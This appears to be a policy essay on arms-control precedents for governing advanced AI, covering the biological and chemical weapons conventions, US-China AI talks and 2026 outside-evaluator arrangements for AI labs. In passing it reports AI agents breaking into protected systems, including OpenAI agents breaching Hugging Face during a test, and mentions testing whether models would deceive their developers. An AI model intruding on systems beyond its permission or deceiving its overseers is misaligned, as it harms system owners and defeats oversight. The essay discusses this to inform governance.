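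The next step came at the Washington summit in September 2026. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House had announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which would meet by November. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry confirmed the talks and the incident channel, but it referred to artificial intelligence and said only that it respected the American wording. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* lists possible topics named by US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, including AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to groups outside government.

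The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Bessent expected the dialogue to cover ways of testing advanced models before release and keeping humans in command. He was speaking on 10 November, the week before Trump and Xi were due to meet in Shenzhen. The agenda included no limits on AI systems and no inspections, so it resembles the 1963 hotline rather than SALT.

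Even a hotline would require each government to first make its companies report serious incidents, according to Paul Triolo, an analyst quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. The two governments would then have to agree on when to tell each other, he says. Transparency conflicts with security here too, because reporting that an AI agent broke into a protected system also reveals to a rival that the agent was capable of it. Triolo expects the channel to last only if the two sides can protect such information.

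Experts from the Brookings and Tsinghua group published more specific ideas shortly before the September summit. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes proposals by Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University. Sisson wants only humans to be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or vital infrastructure. Jiang wants to ban AI from attacking nuclear command systems on its own, and wants the two countries to define "meaningful human control" together. He also proposes a military hotline so that one government could quickly tell the other that an AI operation was an accident. The proposals don't involve inspecting chips or laboratories, and neither government has publicly endorsed them.

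A hotline also works only if someone answers it. In February 2023 Chinese officials refused American calls about a suspected spy balloon. Carla Freeman, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, explains that Chinese officers wait until their leaders have settled on a response, which may take days. An AI-driven exchange of cyberattacks could be over by then. Regular technical contact between lower-ranking staff who are authorized to share basic facts would probably help more than another hotline.

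### Should Washington extend its lead first?

Mahmood reports that some American policymakers want to close loopholes in export controls and stretch their lead to as much as two years before negotiating. They expect China to prefer a deal now to a worse one later. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says in VOA's report that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, and that this makes cooperation harder.

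The INF Treaty gives this view some support. The United States began deploying new missiles in Europe in 1983, and four years later the Soviet Union agreed to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the United States did. But the American missiles were a response to Soviet ones already in place, so they reduced a Soviet lead in that kind of weapon rather than extending an American one. In the first two decades after 1945, when the United States was far ahead, the Soviet Union refused limits on its arsenal and worked to catch up. The SALT talks began only in 1969, after it had largely caught up.

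China could respond to tighter controls in the same way, by investing more in its own chips and hiding more of what it does. The plan would also take at least two years, in a field where models' abilities can change within a few months. Testing methods, definitions and incident reports don't depend on who is ahead, so the two governments could work on them in the meantime.

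## The Biological Weapons Convention, a ban without inspection

Washington and Moscow's nuclear treaties mostly limited things that each side could count by satellite or on-site inspection. In 1972 they also signed the Biological Weapons Convention, a complete ban that gave neither of them any way to check the other. It came into force in March 1975 and was the first treaty to ban a whole class of weapons of mass destruction. *Biological Weapons Convention*, a summary from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), lists 189 parties. *Biological weapons and health security threats*, from the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, lists 190 after Comoros and Kiribati joined in 2025. Egypt, Israel and Syria are among the few countries outside the treaty. A ban on some kind of AI would look similar if governments could agree on the ban but not on inspectors.

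### What the treaty forbids

Article I bans states from ever developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring or keeping microbes or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. It also bans weapons and equipment designed to spread them for hostile purposes. Lawyers call this a general-purpose criterion, which bans any agent held for a hostile purpose without relying on a fixed list.

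The treaty allows a laboratory to keep anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine, but not to grow them to fill bombs. A fermenter, the steel tank in which companies grow microbes for vaccines or enzymes, is legal until someone uses it to make a weapon. Quantity is useful evidence of purpose, because vaccine research does not require a tonne of anthrax bacteria. But the treaty sets no quantity limit for any microbe, so each government decides how much its peaceful work justifies.

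This wording has the great advantage of not going out of date. A list drawn up in 1972 would have missed everything that genetic engineering later made possible, whereas Article I covers even microbes that nobody has invented yet. The Chemical Weapons Convention uses the same criterion but adds lists of chemicals and inspectors. The biological treaty leaves much room for argument because it does not ban research and allows work on defences, which may involve making small amounts of the agent to be defended against.

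### Why nobody insisted on inspection

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already banned the use of biological weapons in war, but states could still build them, and many reserved the right to retaliate with them. In November 1969 President Nixon renounced American biological weapons. His advisers had concluded that they added little to an arsenal that included nuclear weapons, because wind and weather made their effects hard to predict. The weapons could also give poorer countries a cheap means of mass killing. Once the United States had decided to destroy its stocks whatever others did, a treaty required it to give up very little more.

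A British draft of 1969 would have had the UN Secretary-General investigate reported uses of biological weapons. The Soviet Union had long resisted inspection on its territory, and the text it agreed on with the United States in 1971 left out this provision. American officials did not push hard for it because they doubted that inspectors could find much. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, recalls that governments at one stage even considered restrictions on breweries, whose equipment can also grow microbes for weapons.

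Tracking quantities of material, as nuclear inspectors do, would not have helped either, because microbes multiply. A bacterium that divides every half hour produces about a million descendants in ten hours. A government could destroy its stock in front of inspectors, except for one hidden vial, and use that vial to grow the stock back.

American officials therefore accepted that others might cheat, because they thought a cheat would gain little. This reasoning was sound for the United States' own needs, but it depended on other governments thinking as poorly of biological weapons as Nixon's advisers did.

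### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union broke the convention while serving as one of the three governments that kept its official documents. Within about two years of signing, the Soviet leadership set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially made vaccines and other civilian products. Its scientists secretly worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons, alongside the army's own laboratories. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head until 1992, later wrote that about 60,000 people worked in the whole biological weapons programme at its height.

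The first clue was an accident in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and people living downwind began to die. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. The United States raised the matter the following year but could not send inspectors, and some Western scientists believed the Soviet explanation for most of a decade. The KGB had taken the hospital records, but two local pathologists had kept tissue samples and notes.

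President Yeltsin, who had been Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk at the time, admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who had earlier found the meat story plausible, then took a team to the city. They mapped the victims' daytime locations and found that most were in a narrow strip running south from the plant, in line with the wind on 2 April. Animals had died of anthrax farther along the same line. The team's 1994 article in *Science* counted at least 66 deaths and estimated that less than a gram of spores could have caused them. New Paradigms Forum's *Biosecurity, Biological Weapons Nonproliferation, and Their Future* puts the toll above 100, but the lower figure is supported by victims' names and addresses.

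The accident pointed to only one plant. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, revealed the size of the programme after he defected to Britain in 1989. British and American leaders confronted Mikhail Gorbachev with Pasechnik's account. In January 1991, Western experts toured four institutes and saw equipment that made little sense for civilian work, but their hosts denied doing any weapons work.

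Alibek had believed for years that the Americans were cheating too. He wrote that a reciprocal tour of American sites in December 1991, where he found no weapons programme, changed his mind, and he left Biopreparat soon afterwards. People usually object to a ban without inspection because it lets cheats hide. Alibek's story suggests that it also leaves a government that keeps its promise with no way to prove it, and its rival's scientists can tell themselves they are only keeping up.

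Yeltsin ordered an end to the programme in 1992 and agreed with the United States and Britain on mutual visits. The visits stalled within a few years over access to Russia's military laboratories, which no foreign inspector has entered. According to New Paradigms Forum, the Russian government has since gone back to denying that the programme existed.

### Iraq and the missing growth medium

Iraq had signed the Convention in 1972 but had not ratified it when it began making biological weapons in the 1980s. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council required Iraq to ratify the Convention and sent inspectors with far more power than any arms control treaty provides. The inspectors still needed four years to establish that Iraq had produced biological weapons.

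Inspectors made progress by tracing Iraq's imports of growth medium, the nutrient used to grow bacteria. Suppliers' records showed that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of it in 1988, while its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year for diagnosis. About 17 tonnes were missing. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had made anthrax and botulinum toxin in bulk at a plant it had described as an animal feed factory. A month later Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had overseen the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan, and Iraq then admitted filling bombs and missile warheads with biological agents.

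This case is the best evidence that inspectors can detect a biological weapons programme. The inspectors could not tell what the plant was for from its fermenters, but they could compare the quantity of an input with any plausible civilian need. The method depended on suppliers who kept records and on a defeated country that had to keep answering questions.

It is also easy to mistake harmless equipment for part of a biological weapons program. Before the 2003 invasion, American officials claimed that Iraq had mobile weapons laboratories, and soldiers later found two trailers that seemed to match. American investigators concluded that the trailers were almost certainly used to make hydrogen for weather balloons.

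### The protocol that failed

The Soviet and Iraqi revelations persuaded many governments to try to add inspection to the treaty. In 1991 the parties asked a group of experts, known as VEREX, whether this was technically possible. The group met in 1992 and 1993 and assessed 21 measures, from reading scientific journals and studying satellite images to interviewing staff, auditing records and taking samples. It found that no single measure could show whether a state was complying, but some combinations would give useful information.

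Negotiations on a binding protocol began in 1995. By the spring of 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had a draft of about 200 pages. It would have required each state to declare its biodefence programmes, its highest-security laboratories, its vaccine plants and some other sites. A new agency would have visited some of these at random, asked for further visits if a declaration was unclear, and investigated suspected violations.

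In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft and said that no amount of rewording would help. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, argued that the visits would not catch a cheating state, which would leave its secret site off the declaration, and that a clean report might make a guilty state look innocent. He also argued that foreign visitors could learn where American biodefences were weak, or take home drug companies' trade secrets. Wasil and colleagues single out this last worry.

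Simple arithmetic gives the first argument some support. Suppose a country has 2,000 laboratories that handle dangerous microbes, one of which makes weapons, and that a visit arouses suspicion at a guilty laboratory 90% of the time and at an innocent one 1% of the time. Visiting them all would produce about 20 false alarms and probably one true one, so each alarm would have only about a 4% chance of being right.

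If the errors of a second visit were independent of those of the first, revisiting the suspected laboratories would clear nearly all the innocent ones, and a laboratory that still looked suspicious would be guilty about 80% of the time. But an innocent laboratory usually looks suspicious for a lasting reason, such as sealed rooms and a stock of anthrax for vaccine tests, which inspectors would find again on the second visit. The calculation also assumes that the guilty laboratory is among the 2,000.

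Supporters of the protocol replied that it was never meant to prove innocence. Declarations and visits would have forced a cheating state to keep a false story consistent for years, or to build a separate secret site at extra cost and risk. The host could also have covered equipment and papers unrelated to the visit. The American government's complaint that the visits were weak was odd, because its own negotiators had pressed to weaken them.

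In September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed that the Pentagon had built a small germ factory in the Nevada desert from commercially available equipment, to see whether anyone would notice. The factory made only harmless relatives of anthrax. The experiment supported Mahley's view that outsiders would not find a small plant. It also helped the other camp's case, because a rival might take such secret defensive work for a weapons programme, and the United States had not mentioned it in its reports to other parties.

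Mahley was right that the protocol would probably have missed a country that cheated carefully. But the case of Iraq had shown that declarations and records can expose one that is careless, and the United States offered nothing comparable to replace the draft. That December it proposed ending the negotiators' mandate, and they never met again.

### What the parties are left with

Since 1987, governments have exchanged annual reports on matters such as their high-security laboratories, biodefence work, vaccine plants and unusual disease outbreaks. The commitment to file these reports is political and not legally binding, and nobody is responsible for checking whether they are true. For decades most parties filed nothing, and even in recent years only a little over half have filed.

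The Implementation Support Unit, an office in Geneva, collects the reports and organises meetings. It opened in 2007 with three staff and gained a fourth post after 2022. The philosopher Toby Ord once pointed out that the Convention's budget was smaller than that of an average McDonald's restaurant.

A state that suspects another of a violation can ask for consultations. Cuba did so in 1997, when it accused the United States of dropping crop pests from an aircraft, and Russia did so in 2022 over American support for laboratories in Ukraine. Neither meeting produced an agreed finding. Russia then became the first country to use the remaining procedure, a complaint to the Security Council. Only China voted with it for an investigation, while the United States, Britain and France voted against and the other ten members abstained. Russia had offered little evidence for its charge, but any of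 the three opponents could have vetoed the investigation even if the evidence had been good. Russia could likewise veto an investigation into its own laboratories.

The UN Secretary-General can also send experts to investigate alleged uses of biological weapons, but that power lies outside the Convention and does not cover secret production.

### The working group of 2022 to 2026

The parties did not take up verification seriously again until 2022, when they created a working group on strengthening the Convention. The group can adopt measures only by consensus. It was supposed to finish in December 2025 but could not, so it scheduled three more weeks of meetings for 2026.

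CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) gives a daily account of the second of those weeks, in August. The draft report would create a body to advise on new science and another to help poorer countries with peaceful biology. It would also set up a further working group to discuss possible verification measures. American delegates questioned the phrase "legally-binding". Importing countries wanted a way to challenge refusals to sell them materials and equipment, while exporting countries wanted to keep control of those decisions. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports some progress on the science body but no notable progress on the dispute over export refusals. Iran and Russia had objected to the general direction of the draft in earlier sessions.

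By the end of August delegates had agreed on 93.5% of the text, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). That figure includes passages that delegates had accepted only in informal talks, and at the start of the August session several delegates had refused to confirm such passages in the formal meeting. Even the confirmed paragraphs are lost if delegates don't agree on the whole report. The Italian ambassador who had presided over the 2022 conference warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

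The group was due to begin its last five days of meetings on 7 December 2026, and a conference in 2027 would act on its report. The chairman wanted that conference to put some decisions into effect at once, because the next one is not until 2032. Even if the group succeeded completely, the treaty would gain only a place to discuss inspectors.

### Verification by AI

In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The proposal was a surprise after 24 years of American resistance to verification, and Russia called it "brilliant".

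Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, advised other governments not to dwell on the technical weaknesses. He doubted that AI could solve the verification problem by itself, but thought a president who wanted to export American AI might fund useful work, such as tools that help poorer countries compile their annual reports. He also warned that the opportunity was already fading.

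The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, a post on a disarmament blog, reports that the White House published no plan after the speech and that American delegates held a lunchtime event that December instead of submitting a paper to the working group. The flyer, UNODA's *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), advertised a discussion of how AI could help to implement, verify and enforce the treaty. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, suggested that AI could fill in report forms, flag worrying research and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He mentioned verification only in his last paragraph and did not connect it with AI. Despite its praise, Russia blocked the agenda of the parties' annual meeting that same day. The United States seems to have taken no further step, and its delegates' reservations about binding measures in August 2026 suggest that the old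 policy remains in place.

The proposal also had a practical flaw, because an AI system needs data and governments that hide weapons do not volunteer any. Such a system can search trade records, publications and satellite images for patterns that people miss, and one might have found Iraq's growth medium sooner. It could also make inspectors more efficient, but the convention does not provide for inspectors.

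### Did the ban work anyway?

CBW Events argues that biological weapons never became as common as many experts feared, and that the Biological Weapons Convention deserves much of the credit. No government today admits to having them or claims a right to them. The Soviet Union and Iraq built theirs in secret and lied about them, which is some evidence that the rule existed, since they would not have needed to hide lawful weapons. Secrecy also keeps an army from training openly with the weapons.

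The treaty also works through national law. Article IV requires each party to prohibit these weapons on its territory, so a private company or a lone scientist who makes one commits a crime in many countries. This provision doesn't require foreign inspectors, and it applies to private actors, whom arms control usually doesn't cover.

Critics answer that the weapon was not very attractive. Lewis considers biological weapons easy to make but unpredictable, and as likely to infect the attacker as the target. He understates how much they have been used, mentioning only two small attacks. Japan spread plague and other diseases in China during the Second World War, and letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in 2001. Still, his general point is good, and it makes the treaty's effect hard to measure, because generals who did not want the weapon would have left it alone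 without a ban.

A more serious charge is that the treaty helped conceal the largest biological weapons programme in history. Other governments could take Soviet membership as reassurance, and Biopreparat's civilian cover matched the kind of work the treaty allows. But the United States had given up its own weapons before the treaty existed, so the treaty did not lead it to disarm. The Soviet programme dated back to the 1920s and might have grown without the treaty. After Pasechnik revealed the programme, London and Washington could press Gorbachev to keep the promise the Soviet Union had made in the treaty.

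The ban probably discouraged governments that were only mildly tempted by biological weapons, but it made hardly any difference to one that was determined to have them. In recent reports, the State Department says that Russia and North Korea still have offensive programmes. Both deny it, and nobody can settle the dispute without inspectors.

### How far AI resembles biology

Advanced AI closely resembles biological weapons in some respects. One hidden copy of a model's weights, like one hidden vial of bacteria, is enough to restore everything the owner claims to have destroyed. A small team can retrain or modify an existing model in an ordinary office. Published AI methods spread as freely as published biology, and testing whether a model can break into computers involves much the same work as developing it for that purpose.

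Training the most capable models still takes large data centres, which are more conspicuous than anything needed to make a biological weapon. The Convention is therefore a better guide to controlling finished models than to controlling large training runs. For training runs, inspectors may be able to compare a developer's supply of chips with its declared work, as they did with growth medium in Iraq.

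Governments are more tempted by advanced AI than they were by biological weapons, which is a reason to doubt that an AI norm would hold without inspection. Nixon could renounce biological weapons without waiting for Moscow because he did not need them, and no American or Chinese leader thinks of advanced AI that way. Most people are also revolted by the deliberate spread of disease, so any government caught doing it looks monstrous. Few feel anything similar about a large training run. A norm might take hold against a narrow and plainly hostile act, such as letting an AI system attack a country's nuclear command network on its own, because governments would lose little by giving it up.

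### What is a model for?

INSS's *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap*, from the US National Defense University, notes that a treaty against "weapons" can fall short when the weapon is a process that runs from data through design software to laboratory work. AI makes this problem worse. RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) explains that in 2026 scientists reported that AI models had designed entirely new viruses, which infect bacteria and not people. Doctors hope to use such viruses against infections that antibiotics no longer cure.

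Suppose a company adds the same skill to a general-purpose model with ten million users. One user designs a treatment for a hospital, and another tries to make a human virus more dangerous. If the second user produces the virus for a hostile purpose, Article I covers it, however he designed it. It is harder to say whether anyone could use the treaty's test to determine in advance that the model itself was unlawful.

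An inspector couldn't tell a hospital from an attacker by the type of model they use, because both use the same file. Quantity wouldn't help her either, although it exposed Iraq's biological weapons program, because one copy of the model serves a single user or all ten million. She would have to judge by purpose. The company can show from its accounts that its purpose is to sell a useful product. But the attacker's purpose arose months after training, in one conversation among millions, and she could find it only by reading what users type, which would intrude on their privacy.

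A rule based on purpose therefore lets governments punish the attacker and forbid a company to build a model specifically for him, but it doesn't let them sort general-purpose models into lawful and unlawful ones. For those models, governments would have to regulate something they can observe before harm occurs, such as whether the company tested the model for dangerous biological skills and restricted who could use them.

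A rule that bans AI only for certain purposes does not cover accidents. OpenAI was running a test and meant no harm when its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, so a treaty that banned only hostile AI would not have covered the break-in.

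## The Chemical Weapons Convention and the inspection of private industry

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect in April 1997, is the nearest precedent for checking AI developers because it bans weapons by their purpose and sends inspectors to private companies. The Biological Weapons Convention has the same kind of ban but no inspectors. The chemical convention has 193 parties. Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan never signed it, and Israel signed but did not ratify. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, employs the inspectors and reports to an Executive Council of 41 member states.

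### A ban on purposes, with lists attached

Article II counts toxic chemicals and their precursors as weapons unless someone holds them for a permitted purpose, in types and quantities that fit it. This general-purpose criterion gives inspectors little idea of where to look, so the treaty adds three lists of chemicals, called schedules, and a catch-all category for other large plants.

| Category | Example | A company must report above | Inspectors may visit above |
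|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: almost no peaceful use | Sarin | Tiny amounts; a whole country may hold only 1 tonne | Any declared site |
| Schedule 2: some commercial use | Thiodiglycol, for inks and for mustard gas | 1 tonne a year | 10 tonnes a year |
| Schedule 3: large-scale industrial use | Phosgene, for plastics and once a war gas | 30 tonnes a year | 200 tonnes a year |
| Other organic chemicals | Thousands of ordinary products | 200 tonnes a year, or 30 for some types | 200 tonnes a year |

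The limits are lower for the most dangerous chemicals on Schedule 2. Inspectors may visit a plant that handles as little as 10 kilograms of one of them a year, according to *Thresholds*, a page from NACWC, the Indian office that applies the treaty.

Chlorine is on none of the convention's lists of chemicals because waterworks and plastics makers use it in enormous quantities. Using it as a weapon still breaks the treaty, because the ban depends on what a chemical is used for. The lists only determine who must report and whom inspectors visit.

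### One plant, from declaration to report

Suppose a company makes 60 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year and sells it to ink manufacturers. It reports to its government's national authority, an office every party to the convention must set up. The company states how much it made, used and sold in the past year and what it plans for the next. The authority forwards the past year's figures to the OPCW by 31 March, as NACWC's *Guidelines for filling-up declaration forms* explains.

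The OPCW's staff choose which plants to visit. This plant is well above the 10-tonne limit, so they will probably visit it early. How often they return depends on how much risk they think it poses. The national authority and the OPCW normally negotiate an agreement on how inspections will work.

The inspectors give at least 48 hours' notice and stay for up to 96 hours, with government escorts. They compare production and sales records with the declaration, check that the equipment suits the stated process, and look for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals. They can also analyse a sample on site. The analysis software can be set to report only chemicals relevant to the treaty, so the company's other products stay secret.

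Managed access lets inspectors find out what they need to know without learning everything else about a site. A company can cover a control panel, log off its computers, put away papers or let the inspectors pick a few rooms at random instead of opening them all. If it hides something, its government must try to show in another way that the hidden thing is harmless. The treaty sets out these rules most fully for visits to suspected sites, but an Australian law provides for managed access in routine inspections too (Australian Government, 2014).

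Before leaving, the inspectors go through their preliminary findings with the company and its escorts. The government can comment on the final report. If a serious doubt remains, the OPCW's director-general asks the government to explain, and takes the matter to the Executive Council if the explanation does not resolve it. The OPCW cannot fine the company. National law sets any penalties, and the Australian statute makes it an offence to produce listed chemicals outside the terms of a permit, interfere with monitoring equipment or make false statements.

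National law can also weaken the treaty. When Congress passed the American implementing law in 1998, it let the president refuse any inspection that might threaten national security and barred inspectors from sending samples abroad for analysis. The treaty contains no such exceptions. Congress would probably want at least as much protection for AI laboratories, whose secrets matter more to the armed forces than those of an ordinary chemical company.

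### Why the chemical industry agreed

Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran in the 1980s, and Western companies had sold it some of the ingredients and equipment. The scandal gave reputable companies a reason to want a system that could show they were not involved. American and European trade associations advised the negotiators, and companies hosted trial inspections that helped shape the rules on confidentiality. The ban cost companies very little, because there was almost no commercial market for chemical weapons such as sarin.

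The treaty's trade restrictions were another reason to support it. Member states may not trade Schedule 1 chemicals with non-members or, since April 2000, Schedule 2 chemicals. Most Schedule 3 exports to non-members require a certificate stating how the buyer will use the chemical. During the American debate on ratification, the chemical industry's main association estimated that staying out could cost its member companies up to $600 million a year in exports. The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26 on 24 April 1997, five days before it took effect.

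Membership has more than doubled since then, from 87 states. The trade rules cannot explain all of this growth, since many of the later members have almost no chemical industry. Israel, which has a substantial chemical industry, has still not ratified. The rules probably helped most where a government was undecided and its exporters stood to lose sales.

### The record

Eight countries declared a total of about 72,300 tonnes of chemical weapons, and the OPCW verified the destruction of all of it. No other treaty has eliminated as large a quantity of weapons of one kind under international inspection. The United States destroyed its last declared weapon, a sarin rocket, in Kentucky in July 2023, 16 years after the treaty's original deadline.

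The OPCW normally plans 241 industry inspections a year, but it planned only 200 in 2024 and again in 2025. Of those 200, 130 were for plants in the catch-all category. More than 4,000 such plants are open to inspection, so at this rate inspectors would visit the average one about once in 30 years. AI inspectors would have a much easier job in this respect, because so few companies train the most capable models that a team could work permanently inside each one.

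The treaty's strongest power is the challenge inspection. Any member can demand an inspection of any site in another member's territory, declared or not, and the accused government has no right to refuse. The Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote (31 of 41 members) within 12 hours, so a single great power cannot block it the way a permanent member of the UN Security Council can veto a resolution.

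There is no public record of any government requesting a challenge inspection. The OPCW still prepares for them, and published its *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* in July 2025. A government that made a request would risk revealing its intelligence sources, looking foolish if inspectors found nothing, and provoking a request against itself. The accused government can also keep inspectors out of the site for up to 108 hours after they reach the country. That may be too short to clean up a weapons factory, but an AI developer could delete a model in minutes.

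### Syria since 2013

In August 2013 a sarin attack on the Ghouta suburbs of Damascus killed hundreds of people, and by some counts more than 1,400. Under threat of American air strikes, President Bashar al-Assad's government joined the treaty and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals at 26 sites. Although the country was in a civil war, international teams removed the declared chemicals by mid-2014.

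The declaration was incomplete, and the attacks continued. i24NEWS's *OPCW restores Syria's voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* reports that UN and OPCW investigators repeatedly found that government forces had used sarin and chlorine, which Syria and Russia denied. Removing the declared stock still helped, because the army afterwards relied mostly on chlorine, which is much less deadly than sarin.

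In November 2017 Russia vetoed an extension for the joint UN and OPCW team that had been identifying who was behind chemical attacks in Syria. The following June the OPCW's members, none of whom has a veto, voted to let the organisation identify attackers itself. Their penalty for Syria's gassing of civilians was mild. In 2021 they suspended its voting rights, the first time they had done this to any member, as the Associated Press's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026) notes.

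al-bab's *Syria's non-compliance over chemical weapons causes a dilemma* (2020), a commentary on a website about Arab politics, explains that the treaty assumes willing members and so has no real enforcement mechanism. That slightly overstates the case, because members can suspend a violator's rights, recommend joint measures against it and refer it to the Security Council. But with Russia protecting Syria in the Security Council, the OPCW had little else to use.

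*Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019), a law journal article, argues that the United States and its allies should have requested a challenge inspection instead of bombing Syria in April 2018. The request would have been worth making, since Russia could not have stopped it alone and a Syrian refusal would have been a further, obvious breach of the convention. However, an inspection could at best have exposed hidden chemical weapons, and exposure had already failed to deter the Syrian government.

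After rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, the new authorities let inspectors in. The United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria’s Chemical Weapons* reports that, according to Syria's delegate to the Security Council, inspectors made eight trips to 23 sites in about a year. More than 100 undeclared sites may have been involved in the old programme. A note by the OPCW (2026) describes a visit to one location that Assad's weapons experts had revealed in August 2025.

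For a decade, OPCW inspectors suspected that Syria was hiding chemical weapons but could not reach them. In May 2026 they found dozens of undeclared chemical bombs and rockets. The Executive Council restored Syria's voting rights in July, and in August OPCW teams verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs. Asharq Al-Awsat reports that Syria has also handed over more than 100,000 pages of documents. Arab News' *Syria outlines efforts to tackle Assad chemical weapons legacy at OPCW meeting* reports that Syria now wants a timetable for ending the special measures against it.

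### Novichok

In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its entire declared stock of chemical weapons, nearly 40,000 tonnes. Less than six months later, attackers in the English city of Salisbury put Novichok, a nerve agent from a family developed in the Soviet Union, on the front door handle of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy. He and his daughter were poisoned but survived. Dawn Sturgess, a local woman, died in July 2018 after spraying herself with the nerve agent from a discarded perfume bottle. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, and Russia denied it.

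At Britain's request, OPCW experts took samples and confirmed the chemical's identity, but their task did not include finding out who had used it. They did similar work for Germany in 2020, after the poisoning of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Western governments imposed the penalties themselves, expelling Russian diplomats and adding sanctions. No government requested a challenge inspection in Russia.

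The members also updated the schedules. OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022) records the first amendment, in 2019, which added three families of chemicals and one individual chemical to Schedule 1. The additions included Novichoks. Using them as weapons was already illegal under Article II, but members now had to declare any they held.

Routine inspections could hardly have prevented these attacks. The treaty's thresholds suit the quantities armies need, which run to tonnes of a chemical, but the poison used in Salisbury fitted in a perfume bottle.

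### The same steps for an AI developer

A developer could declare its large training runs and groups of chips to a national authority, which would pass the figures to an international body. Under a two-level system like the chemical treaty's, developers might report training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP and allow inspections for those above 10²⁶. Unlike the chemical limits, these thresholds would need frequent revision as training became more efficient. The declarations would also have to cover models that a company uses only internally, such as those behind the July attack on Hugging Face.

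Managed access would be harder to arrange for AI companies than for chemical plants. Chemical inspectors can test for a listed chemical with an instrument that doesn't reveal the recipe. People who examine an AI company want to know whether a model would deceive its developer or whether its safeguards would fail. To judge that, they may need the training data, internal test results and candid conversations with staff. Information that a company regards as a trade secret can also be evidence of danger, and this has already caused disputes, according to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report published by NDTV.

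AI companies also have more to lose than chemical companies did. The chemical industry accepted a ban on products it did not want to sell, but an AI developer's most capable model may be its main source of income as well as the model that most concerns inspectors.

### Who inspects AI companies in 2026

Several arrangements from 2026 resemble parts of the Chemical Weapons Convention's system, though all are American and none is a treaty. Two involve METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, also mentioned below, study the behavior or inner workings of AI models.

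| Arrangement | Who inspects | What they may see | What follows a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | An auditor or evaluator the company hires | The text sets no terms of access | A committee of the company's board oversees the repair; no legal penalty |
| Anthropic's programme | Six METR staff | About as much as Anthropic's own risk assessors, with some exclusions | METR can publish it, subject to narrow redactions |
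| OpenAI's programme | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire | Selected models, records and staff | Public reports, subject to redactions; OpenAI decides what to change |
| Illinois law, from 2028 | An independent auditor the company hires | Evidence on whether it follows its own safety framework | The state receives a report and can seek penalties for violations |

Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September. Each company promises internal controls on its models, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to receive the reports. The Accord does not appoint a common auditor or choose a testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so each company could pass a different test.

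On 3 December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Trump called the Accord "morally binding", and Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism. It might gain some legal force indirectly, because the Federal Trade Commission could charge a company with deception for advertising audits it did not carry out. The Commission is already investigating several AI companies.

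Anthropic has gone further than the Accord requires. In October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. The six METR staff have company computers, office space and internal tools, but they can't see customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, though it can require redactions in categories set in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. That last right is valuable because readers will at least know when METR thinks the company has withheld something it should have disclosed.

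Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compares METR's access to bank supervision, in which examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. But bank examiners answer to a regulator that can order a bank to change, while METR can only publicize its findings and works there because Anthropic invited it. Most other evaluators have less favorable terms than METR. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, needs Anthropic's approval before it publishes.

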